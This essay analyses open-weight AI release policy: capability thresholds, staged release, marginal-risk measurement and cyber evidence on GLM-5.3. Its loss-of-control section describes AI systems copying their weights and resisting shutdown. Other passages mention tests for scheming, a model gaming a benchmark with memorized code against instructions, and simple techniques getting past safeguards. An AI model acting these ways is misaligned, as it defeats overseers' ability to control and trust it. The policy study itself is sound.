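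In his statement, Amodei disputes the July industry letter on whether broad access will help defenders more than attackers. He thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more. Neither side has shown that its view holds in general, and the answer probably differs between software, which defenders can patch, and biology, where they may have to develop a vaccine.

### The missing threshold

The conclusion applies to models "above some level of capability", but nobody has established what that level is. The harm is defined by deaths and damage, and a developer can't tell from a model's test scores whether the model could cause it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

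Two of the main texts use different measures for the threshold. Partnership on AI treats a model as frontier if, among other things, it is significantly more capable than the current state of the art. By that test, an open model that trails the best closed ones by several months may not count, whatever it can do. Seger and her co-authors avoided the word "frontier" for this reason. They prefer to judge a model's capabilities in absolute terms, because a model that can help make a weapon stays dangerous after more capable ones appear. Their approach is the better basis for a rule about harm, although it is harder to apply.

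A vague threshold makes it easy to keep predicting that the next model will cross it. Developers have published several generations of open models since 2023, and no catastrophe on the scale Seger and her co-authors had in mind has followed. This is some evidence against their advice about the next generation, but weaker evidence against their argument, which depends on what future models can do.

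Uncertainty also gives a developer a reason to wait, because it can publish a model later but can't take back one it has already published. While it waits, though, hospitals, researchers and small companies go without the model, and the argument includes no point at which the developer has waited long enough.

### Who gains from closed weights

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, has accused lobbyists for large companies of exaggerating AI's dangers to bring in licences that would impede open competitors. LeCun thinks closed systems will soon shape what everyone reads and are a greater danger to society than any imagined catastrophe from misuse of open ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes both in its review of the debate. In July 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics also warned of regulatory capture, in which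 companies benefit from the rules meant to restrain them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported the warning and noted that closed developers stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open models. After OpenAI and Google signed the July industry letter, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic as the only one left defending a business model that all three companies still depend on.

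Amodei replies that a ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, and that this has never been his goal. He also supports exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, from mandatory tests. But however sincere he is, two of his three measures, the limits on chips and on distillation, would slow the Chinese developers whose cheap models compete with Anthropic's.

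Commercial interest can't be the whole explanation for Anthropic's position, since OpenAI and Google have the same interest and signed the letter. It also doesn't show that any of the premises is false. Most of Seger's co-authors worked at universities and research institutes, which had no models to sell. The concern about commercial interest is a good reason to have someone other than the AI companies set and run the tests, because a company that sells closed models shouldn't decide which open ones are too dangerous.

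### Loss of human control

The argument so far assumes a user who wants to do harm. Some researchers also worry that, even without a malicious user, AI systems could begin to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, explains why open weights might make this worse. Future systems may be able to obtain computing power, copy their own weights to new servers and adapt when people try to shut them down, which researchers call autonomous replication and adaptation. Some of these systems might spread widely without being able to do large-scale harm. But if a developer released the weights of one that could also cause a catastrophe, it could be extraordinarily difficult to stop.

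The developer of a closed model can shut it down by switching off its servers, provided no copy has got out. After a release, the authorities would have to find every copy to shut the model down, and frontier models are small enough that a dangerous one could very likely run on a cluster nobody monitors. Even if the developer had shared the weights with only a few organisations, it would be very hard to verify that none of them had made another copy. Public weights also let a careless user run the model without restraints, even if its developer might never have done so.

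Seger and her co-authors mentioned such abilities in 2023 but called them more speculative than the other dangers. In their framework for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai (Zhipu), Tse, Galeev and colleagues leave loss of control off the list of risks that open release makes worse. Their reason is that there is "no substantial evidence" that open release increases this risk compared with closed release, and they say they will add it if such evidence appears. The framework still includes loss of control among its "red lines", the outcomes it treats as unacceptable.

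Z.ai publishes its own models, so it benefits from a shorter list. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whose contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also keeps loss of control separate from the safety of open models. It links loss of control to developers that use AI to oversee their own AI. The Consensus gives the framework only limited support, though, because Galeev was one of its three lead writers and Tse sat on its steering committee.

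There is a reasonable case for leaving out the risk that a model could escape human control. The most capable models are closed, so such a model would probably appear inside a company first. The system that got into Hugging Face was an experimental one that OpenAI was still testing. Open weights also let outside researchers study how models evade oversight and look for ways to prevent it.

But the lack of evidence is not very reassuring here, because the clearest evidence would be a published model that people had tried and failed to shut down, and by then it would be too late to keep the weights closed. Tests on closed models could give an earlier warning. If a company found that its own model could copy itself and resist shutdown, and promptly told others, they would have about as long to decide whether to publish models with the same abilities as open developers lag behind, which would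 be several months if the current gap persists.

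## The case for releasing in stages

A developer can give a new model to a few security teams first, then to paying customers, and later publish the weights for anyone to download if nothing alarming turns up. People who favour this approach want the developer to use the time before publication to learn about the model and let others prepare.

### OpenAI's release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse. It had trained GPT-2 in four sizes and published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters, that month. It released the version with 355 million parameters in May, the one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

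During those nine months OpenAI gave outside researchers early access to the larger versions. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. Teams at the universities of Oregon and Texas examined the model's biases and whether software could still recognise its writing after fine-tuning. OpenAI also published samples from all four sizes so that others could build detectors.

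*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI staff found people on public forums discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no sign that any of them had the skill or the plans to do it. The staff thought press coverage of the launch had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. They could not observe governments or sophisticated criminals. Researchers at Cornell found that each increase in the model's size did less to make its text harder for people to recognise as machine-written.

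Meanwhile, students at Brown University published a model similar to GPT-2, partly to show that it could be done. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who later helped to found EleutherAI, made his own version but decided not to publish it after talking to researchers. By November OpenAI had concluded that secrecy would no longer work, because it had already described GPT-2 and motivated people could copy it.

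It is hard to tell whether the delay prevented any harm. Little misuse appeared, which could mean that staging worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The copies do show that a developer can delay access to a model's capabilities only until someone else publishes a similar one.

Each of OpenAI's stages permanently put the weights of a larger model on the internet, so OpenAI was using each small, irreversible step to judge the next, larger one. Developers today usually widen access to a single model instead, so they can reverse every step except the last.

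### Two questions from Thinking Machines

Thinking Machines bases its release policy on whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. Judging the model's safety means testing what harmful tasks it can complete, how easy it is to use and what happens when someone removes its guardrails. The world's readiness depends on defences outside the company, such as whether organisations can patch their software early or catch an attack in progress. Those defences can improve while the model stays the same, so a model that is too risky to publish today may be acceptable in a year.

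The company therefore aims to choose the most open option the evidence supports at each step, and to let each release inform the next. It acknowledges that defenders need to work with capable models to build defences, but that each widening of access also lets in more people who might misuse them, so it proposes starting with the people most likely to help.

Trusted defenders can query the model first and fix the weaknesses they find. Anthropic gave selected organisations this kind of early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, through Project Glasswing. Vetted defenders can then fine-tune the model. The winners of a US government contest in automated cyber-defence, for example, had fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. Safety researchers can get access to the model's weights and activations to study how it fails. Finally, the public can use the model through a monitored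 service, which may reveal kinds of misuse that would grow once the controls are removed.

With hosted fine-tuning, customers train the model on their own data and with their own methods, while the provider keeps the weights, monitors use and can cut anyone off. Casper and colleagues say that a developer planning to publish the weights will usually not want to restrict the training data at this stage, because it wants to see what people would do with the model after release. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service called Tinker, thinks this approach captures most of the benefits of openness. But a hospital that can't send its records elsewhere, or a government that fears losing access, would get much less from Tinker than from downloading the weights.

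### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling, its first model, in July 2026 without an initial period of restricted access. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, and Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* describes it as accepting text, images and audio. The weights were available on launch day, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), though the company withheld those of the smaller Inkling-Small until it had finished testing. This fits the company's rule, because it had concluded that the evidence supported full release as an option.

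It reached that conclusion by comparing Inkling with open models that people could already download. Its internal tests had three tracks:

- **Dangerous dual-use fields.** These tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offensive hacking. They measured both what the model knew and whether it could apply that knowledge in realistic settings.
- **General misuse.** The model received direct requests for harmful content, and also harmful tasks to carry out with tools.
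- **Content in several modalities.** Testers paired harmful prompts with benign look-alikes, in 17 languages and as text, images and audio.

Harmful prompts are paired with harmless look-alikes because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on harmful prompts alone. To do well on the pairs, a model has to tell the two apart. Testing in several languages and modalities matters because a model may refuse a request typed in English but answer the same request spoken in another language. Inkling and Inkling-Small performed about the same as other open-weight models on all three tracks.

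Four outside organisations also tested the models before release. Scale AI looked for violations of the developer's rules for the model, and Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, including those about suicide, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge about weapons and hacking. Apollo Research tested for behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, such as scheming, sabotage and noticing that a test is under way. None found abilities that would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open models, and those that compared safeguards did not find Inkling's to be meaningfully weaker.

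The company then fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the dual-use tests. These versions offered no help with weapons or hacking beyond what comparable open models could give. Earlier in 2026, Casper and colleagues had written that, to their knowledge, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release, so Inkling's developer did more than most. But as the company describes it, the study only trained the models not to refuse, while an attacker with specialist data could also try to teach a model something new.

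Thinking Machines concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. Its account gives no scores, so readers have to trust its description, "in line with other open-weight models". Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the model card much shorter than he expected from American laboratories. The company's conclusion is still plausible, because stronger models were already available to download. But readers can infer little from it about how the company would treat a model more capable than those, and Thinking Machines accepts that its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier.

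### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai is more formal. Tse and colleagues took an existing risk framework for frontier models, which Concordia AI had written with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and looked for the parts that fail once a developer has given up control of the weights. The result has six stages, which are stages of managing risk and not of widening access:

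1. **Identification.** The developer lists how a release could cause harm, for example through misuse it can't see or a flaw that spreads to every product built on the model.
2. **Thresholds.** It sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings.
3. **Analysis.** It tests the model, including versions that someone has tampered with, to see whether it has crossed a yellow line.
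4. **Evaluation.** It places the model in a green, yellow or red zone, which determines how it may release the model.
5. **Mitigation.** It reduces the risk, mostly before publication, for instance by filtering dangerous material out of the training data.
6. **Governance.** It assigns responsibility, and companies that adapt or host the model do the same for their part.

A developer can publish a green-zone model in full if the risk would remain broadly acceptable even after someone removed the model's safeguards. It should choose a staged or restricted release for a yellow-zone model. It suspends the release of a red-zone model until it has re-evaluated the model.

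The framework uses four dimensions to judge how much risk a release creates. The deployment environment is where people run the model and the rules and oversight that apply there. The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, including criminals, careless operators and faults in the model itself. Enabling capability is what the model can do without its safeguards, especially any ability that a particular attack needs to succeed. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, through measures such as better cyber-defence and screening of DNA orders. A release crosses a threshold when the combined risk from the first three dimensions exceeds what society can absorb.

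Tse and colleagues want lower warning triggers for open models than for closed ones, and each of the first three dimensions gives a reason. The developer of a closed model controls the deployment environment, so its filters and account bans reduce the risk, while an open model may be deployed anywhere. A closed service can also turn away some users, whereas publishing a model makes it available to everyone at once, from ordinary users to teams with as much money and skill as the developer.

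The third reason is that an open model has to be judged by the most that a well-resourced user could get out of it, while a closed model can be judged by what the finished service will do. Suppose, for illustration, that a closed model needs extra precautions once it can complete half the steps of some attack. If an open model completes a third of the steps as released but half after fine-tuning, its threshold for precautions has to be no higher than a third. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the difference between a model with its safeguards and one without them grows with model size, so the largest models may need the widest margin.

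Tse and colleagues acknowledge that people have also used fine-tuning services to override the guardrails of closed, hosted models. They think the triggers for open models could rise over time if outside researchers find threats early and defenders use the weights to build protections.

The framework doesn't specify how much lower the triggers should be. It relies on a holistic judgement across the four dimensions and gives no formula, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. Resilience is particularly hard to judge. The framework refers to the resilience of "the receiving society", but a published model reaches every society at once, including those with the weakest hospitals and cyber-defences. A cautious developer would have to plan for those societies, and then very few capable models might qualify as green.

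### The weeks between service and download

Several developers now offer a model as a service first and publish its weights days or weeks later.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Weights published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 15 July | 15 July | None |
| Kimi K3 | 17 July | 27 July | 10 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 28 August | 14 days |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | By 10 August | 15 October | At least 66 days |

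Meta published the last of these as Muse Spark Open, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). The count in the table starts on the day Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported Meta's promise to publish the weights within a few weeks.

A gap of this kind may have nothing to do with safety. While the weights are private, only the developer can sell access to the model. It may also be short of computing capacity. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot AI had to stop taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it could not meet demand. Publishing the weights let other companies serve some of those customers.

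Z.ai cited safety as its reason for holding back GLM-5.3, whose hacking ability had grown faster than the company expected, according to the model card. Baptista and Chen of Reuters quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI as saying that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay this way before. Z.ai first gave selected security partners access in controlled settings and planned to widen access while it strengthened the safeguards. Tse and colleagues later presented the release as an example of the approach in their framework, but Z.ai employees helped write that framework and were in effect praising their own company.

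The short first stage gave partners a chance to look for flaws in their software before everyone else had the model. But Z.ai said on the first day that it expected to publish the model in about two weeks, and did so exactly two weeks later, which suggests that the tests were unlikely to change the decision. A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, a competitor, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques still got past the model's safeguards in at least 64% of their simulated tests.

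Two weeks is also short for studying a system's social effects. Solaiman wrote in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that substantial research of this kind generally takes several weeks, months or sometimes years. Thinking Machines points out that slow stages have a drawback too, because AI improves so quickly that what defenders learn from one model may soon be out of date. Both can be right, because two weeks may be enough to patch the worst flaws that a model finds in a few important programs, but not to learn how millions of people will use the model.

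### Delays that never end

Supporters of open release worry that a developer can describe any refusal to publish a model as a stage in its release. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026, it would not say whether the weights would follow. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta kept the stronger Muse Wonder proprietary for security and performance reasons. OpenAI's history also gives these supporters some reason to worry. After it published the full GPT-2 in November 2019, it released no new open-weight language model until gpt-oss, almost six years later.

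Thinking Machines says its stages do not have to end in publication. That is reasonable, since a test that every model passes would be pointless. The company has promised a more detailed framework, but it has not yet settled what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next, what should halt it or how to measure whether the world is ready. Until a developer publishes such conditions, outsiders can't tell whether it withheld a model because the model failed a safety test or because it was too profitable to give away.

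The developer also chooses who gets early access, and testers may soften their findings for fear of losing it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the participants instead, mainly to widen the range of testers. Such a board would also protect critics better than the present arrangement. If it could set deadlines, developers would have less room to delay indefinitely.

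### The step that nobody can reverse

Opponents of releasing the most capable models object that a staged release still ends with the weights public. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes a post in which Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. In April 2025 outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss, an open-weight model that had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues compared the two.

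The monitored stages may also miss the most dangerous users. A criminal who knows the weights will be public in two weeks has no reason to reveal a plan on a service that records every request. Monitoring is better at catching careless or impatient users, and at showing how well-meaning users get into trouble. The developer has to rely on its own worst-case tests to estimate what a patient attacker could do.

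A leak can also end a stage early. In 2022 Stability AI offered Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing it, and the weights leaked 12 days later. The risk of theft grows with each additional partner that holds a copy of the weights.

Engineers have proposed ways to give users some of the benefits of a download while the developer keeps control. One is to split the model, so that some layers run on the user's computer and the rest on the developer's server. The two parts must exchange data for every token, which slows the model down, and Casper and colleagues note that attackers may be able to reconstruct the hidden layers. Another is to encrypt the model so that it works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, though, and Kimi K3 has tens of thousands of times as many.

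A careful decision about each model can still produce a bad total. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk add up over successive releases, even when each one looks acceptable by itself. If every release carried an independent 1% chance of a disaster, a figure chosen only for the arithmetic, then the chance of at least one disaster in ten releases would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

They therefore ask developers to review periodically whether the threshold for release should change. A developer can do this for its own models, but several companies in at least two countries now publish models near the frontier, and none of them is responsible for the combined effect of these releases.

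Supporters of staging can accept most of this and still argue that it is better than publishing at once, because a developer that finds a serious danger during a private stage can call off the release. That argument works only if the developer would do so. GLM-5.3's fixed two weeks and Inkling's launch-day release are weak evidence of that, since neither company had test results that forced it to give up a planned release.

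## How to measure the risk an open release adds

Thinking Machines published Inkling partly because people could already download open models with similar abilities. Someone could accept all of Inkling's test results and still object to that comparison, because the model might look riskier compared with a world without open models, or without AI at all. Supporters and opponents of open release often first disagree about what to compare a new model with.

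Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to some baseline. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging open models by how much risk they add to that from closed models and from older technology such as web search. "Marginal" here means additional, not small. Some readers misunderstood this, and Kapoor and colleagues corrected them in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that catastrophes are rare, so there is little data from which to estimate their total probability, but measuring marginal risk can be useful even when nobody knows that probability. Measuring marginal risk is also fairer, because without a comparison, a government might restrict open models for something that closed models or a search engine make just as easy.

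### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from computer security. They tried it on two kinds of misuse, finding flaws in software automatically and making fake sexual images of real people. An analyst takes six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. A lone hacker and a state agency work in different ways.
2. Describe the existing risk without open models. People made fake sexual images with Photoshop long before image generators, and attackers already had automated tools for finding software flaws.
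3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters, criminal laws and services that get known images taken down.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. The analyst can also compare an open release with a closed one, but shouldn't assume that the closed model's safeguards work.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Software companies can use AI to find their own flaws first. Image generators, though, run on laptops and phones, so it is generally not feasible to stop them spreading.
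6. State the assumptions, for instance that defenders will keep having better tools than attackers.

In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images. A fine-tuned image model lets someone make pictures of a particular person without the editing skill that Photoshop requires. Their judgement about software assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, so it has to be checked again as models improve.

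Researchers are still working on the first step. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) is meant to help developers classify possible attackers before publishing a model's weights.

### How earlier studies scored

Kapoor and colleagues then chose one earlier study of each of seven kinds of misuse and checked whether it covered the six steps.

| Misuse studied | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Added risk | Ease of defence | Assumptions |
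|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised scam emails | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Cyberattacks | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Disinformation | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Voice-cloning scams | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Fake sexual images of adults | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
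| Child sexual abuse images | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Four of the seven papers gave no evidence of added risk. One of these was the 2023 paper led by Seger, a main source of the case against releasing the most capable models. Its discussion of cyberattacks did not cover how common malware attacks already were, or compare open models with closed ones or with information on the web.

Only the study of child sexual abuse images covered every step. It found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums it examined, and that most of the computer-generated material came from versions of Stable Diffusion. There can therefore be clear evidence that a release adds risk while the amount it adds is still small.

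Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study may still be right, but doesn't by itself show that open models add risk. Some of the seven studies weren't designed to compare open models with anything. The scores are also the judgement of a group with some stake in the result, since several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI.

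The scores help explain why opponents and supporters of open release argue about different questions. An opponent shows that an open model can give accurate information about a dangerous virus, and a supporter replies that the same information is on the web. Both can be right. But the scores don't determine which side has the burden of proof, because a "No" under added risk may only mean that nobody has checked for it.

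Researchers usually look for added risk by running an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 describes early studies in which people with a 2023 chatbot found information about biological weapons at similar rates to people with only the internet. This design measures how much AI helps beyond what the internet already provides. To measure what publishing the weights adds, researchers would also need a group that used a comparable closed model with its safeguards on.

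### One point or four

Suppose, purely for illustration, that some kind of attack succeeds in 5% of attempts when the attacker has no AI. With the open models people can already download, it succeeds in 8%. A developer tests a new open model and finds that it would raise the figure to 9%. The release adds

9% − 8% = 1 percentage point

compared with existing open models, and

9% − 5% = 4 percentage points

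compared with no AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, calls a world without modern AI the pre-AI baseline. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available. The paper found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about saying which one they used.

Both figures are correct. Someone deciding whether to publish this model needs the one-point figure, because the existing models will stay public either way and withholding the new one can prevent only the last point. The four-point figure is useful for judging whether AI has made the attack too easy.

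*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that people should state the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. In the example, one percentage point means ten more successful attacks for every 1,000 attempts, which might be a nuisance if the attack steals passwords and a disaster if it shuts down hospitals. The success rate also leaves out how many people try. If the new model led more people to try, and attempts rose from 1,000 to 1,500, successful attacks would rise from 80 to 135, although the success rate would still be only one point higher.

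### Why small increases can add up

Once the 9% model is public, it becomes part of the baseline. The next developer compares its own 10% model with it and again finds an increase of one point. If this continues, then after *n* releases the attack succeeds in

(8 + *n*)%

of attempts. After ten releases that is 18%, more than three times the rate without AI, yet every developer could truthfully say that its model had added only one point.

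*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines could let the total risk rise undetected. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 calls this the "boiling frog" scenario, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating.

OpenAI's gpt-oss shows how a baseline moves. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI reports comparing versions of gpt-oss that it had fine-tuned for harm with its closed model o3 and with existing open models. The paper found that o3 did better, and that gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capabilities beyond those of the open models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objected that this baseline was a "moving target". Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had released open models of similar capability without presenting similar tests.

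Companies have also written such comparisons into their safety policies. Williams and colleagues found that, by October 2025, at least six of the 13 organisations with published frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic and OpenAI said they might weaken their own safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model with less protection, though OpenAI promised to announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked Google DeepMind down for allowing such comparisons to justify deployment.

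Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can weaken its safeguards like this without increasing the total risk of misuse. For that risk not to rise, attackers would have to know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. The last condition is unlikely to hold. Even then, accidental harm, such as bad health advice, would probably rise because more people would be using a poorly protected model.

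Meta's framework counted a model as a critical risk only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model". Read literally, that means neither of two equally dangerous models might count as a critical risk, because the other could cause the same catastrophe. Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to the case of a worker who gets cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough. Each mine's owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure in their mine, but courts in some countries would hold all five liable.

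### Fixed limits and other replies

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* concludes that companies or regulators must set a stable limit on tolerable risk before they use marginal risk. If the limit in the example were 10%, the 9% and 10% models would pass and the 11% model would fail, even though it also adds only one percentage point. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a similar idea in its members' frameworks, which set thresholds at which a developer may pause deployment until it has adequate protections.

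A fixed limit on total risk stops it from gradually rising, but requires estimating that total, which measuring marginal risk was supposed to avoid. It also puts the whole burden on the developer whose release first reaches the limit, even if earlier releases added most of the risk. And if the models already public exceed the limit, refusing a new one can't lower the total.

Developers could instead compare every new model with a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023. That would show the total increase, but the increase would become harder to measure as researchers ran out of people who had never worked with AI. Any developer could make a modest improvement now by reporting the increase over both baselines.

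European transport regulators use a stricter comparison, requiring a new system to be no more dangerous than the best existing ones. The 9% model would fail that test. This rule would prevent any build-up, but it could also block a very useful open model because it is slightly better than its predecessors at one dangerous task. *Beyond the Binary* drops the comparison with other models and proposes tiers of openness that depend on how safe a developer has shown its model to be.

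The build-up isn't inevitable, because defences can improve too. If software companies fixed enough flaws to cut the success rate with the new model from 9% to 6%, the attack would be less dangerous than before the release. Similar models may also each add almost no risk beyond what the others already pose.

### How official reports have used marginal risk

The US telecommunications agency built its 2024 review of open weights around marginal risk. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

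- it is greater when a model's weights are public than when they are closed;
- it is greater than the risk from other technologies and from less capable AI models;
- it goes beyond the risk from weights that are already public.

The model in the example adds one point under the last condition. NTIA included that condition because restrictions work best on weights that nobody has published yet. But the agency also warned that the existence of equally unsafe models doesn't make it wise to publish another.

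NTIA found that risks meeting all three conditions are hard to assess, because most research covers models that have already been released. Evidence that would justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release. NTIA suggested watching the best closed models for early warnings. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since begun publishing measurements of how far open models trail the best closed ones at hacking.

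The *International AI Safety Report* was more cautious about judging openness by marginal risk in 2026 than in 2025. The January 2025 edition described a "high-level consensus" in favour of the method, but noted that most research on open models didn't measure marginal risk. The 2026 edition presents the method as "one approach" and calls it complex in practice, because a model's effects depend on what happens after people start using it.

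### Whether benefits face the same test

NTIA applied its three conditions to benefits as well as risks, but few others have measured benefits that way. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that the economic benefits of open models were "largely undocumented" and asked competition regulators to measure them. They also acknowledged that their six steps aren't enough to decide whether to release a model, because the steps don't weigh benefits against risks or count what people lose if the weights stay private. Tse and colleagues' November 2026 framework lists 13 benefits of open weights, from offline use to competition, but doesn't estimate the size of any.

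Existing estimates mostly concern open models as a group. Nagle and Yue's figure of $24.8 billion in possible savings, for example, doesn't measure what the next release would save. A hospital that already runs a good open model gains only what the new one does better, which may be slight.

Anyone who counts only the risk a release adds to that of existing models should therefore count only the benefit it adds too. Supporters sometimes credit a release with everything open models have made possible, and opponents sometimes blame it for dangers that existing models already pose. Even if risks and benefits are measured against the same baseline, people still have to decide how many successful attacks a given benefit is worth. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* expects governments to answer that differently, depending on their priorities and the model.

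## Evidence from cybersecurity

Hacking offers the best chance to compare predictions about open models with later events. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could break into software largely by itself, and people on both sides of the debate predicted what would happen if criminals obtained such a model. In August the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which nearly matches Mythos Preview on one important test.

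Reports about AI and hacking often mix up flaws, exploits and harm. A flaw is a mistake in a program that could let an attacker in. An exploit is code that uses the flaw, for instance to copy files from someone's computer. Harm follows only if an attacker uses the exploit to damage a real target. A model that finds thousands of flaws may harm nobody, and it may do a lot of good if the software's maintainers learn about them before attackers do.

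### The flaws GLM-5.3 found

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, Axios reported at the launch on 14 August. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws in real software, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), Z.ai's own figures show the model matching Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at finding flaws but falling well behind at exploiting them.

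Z.ai also ran the model on 269 real software projects and reported 2,436 flaws, 1,097 of them of medium to high severity. The flaws were in operating systems, browsers and network software. Some were about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), so human experts had presumably missed them for decades.

Z.ai's total may overstate the number of real flaws if it includes reports that nobody has checked. *GLM-5.3* (2026), a review of the launch by the software company noze, cites the paper that introduced CyberGym. That paper reports 759 crashes, but manual checks confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws, or about one for every 84 crashes.

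Memorized code can also inflate the results. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model drew on code memorized in training, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Sometimes this code gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it only supported what the model had already found. The model repeatedly wrote out memorized code even when Irregular told it not to. A model can find a planted flaw by comparing the program with the correct version it memorized, but this doesn't help with a flaw that has been there from the start. CyberGym may have the same weakness, because it also uses known flaws in real software. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so memorization probably distorts the scores more than the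 comparison between models.

### The exploits it built

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published its assessment on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano and colleagues, who published Anthropic's own tests 12 days later. In those tests GLM-5.3 built working browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, as Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports. If both models had 410 attempts, their success rates were

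50 ÷ 410 ≈ 12.2% and 56 ÷ 410 ≈ 13.7%.

Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about half the time by chance, so the test doesn't show that Mythos Preview is better.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Japan's AI Safety Institute, which has less at stake, also found a large improvement. It reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

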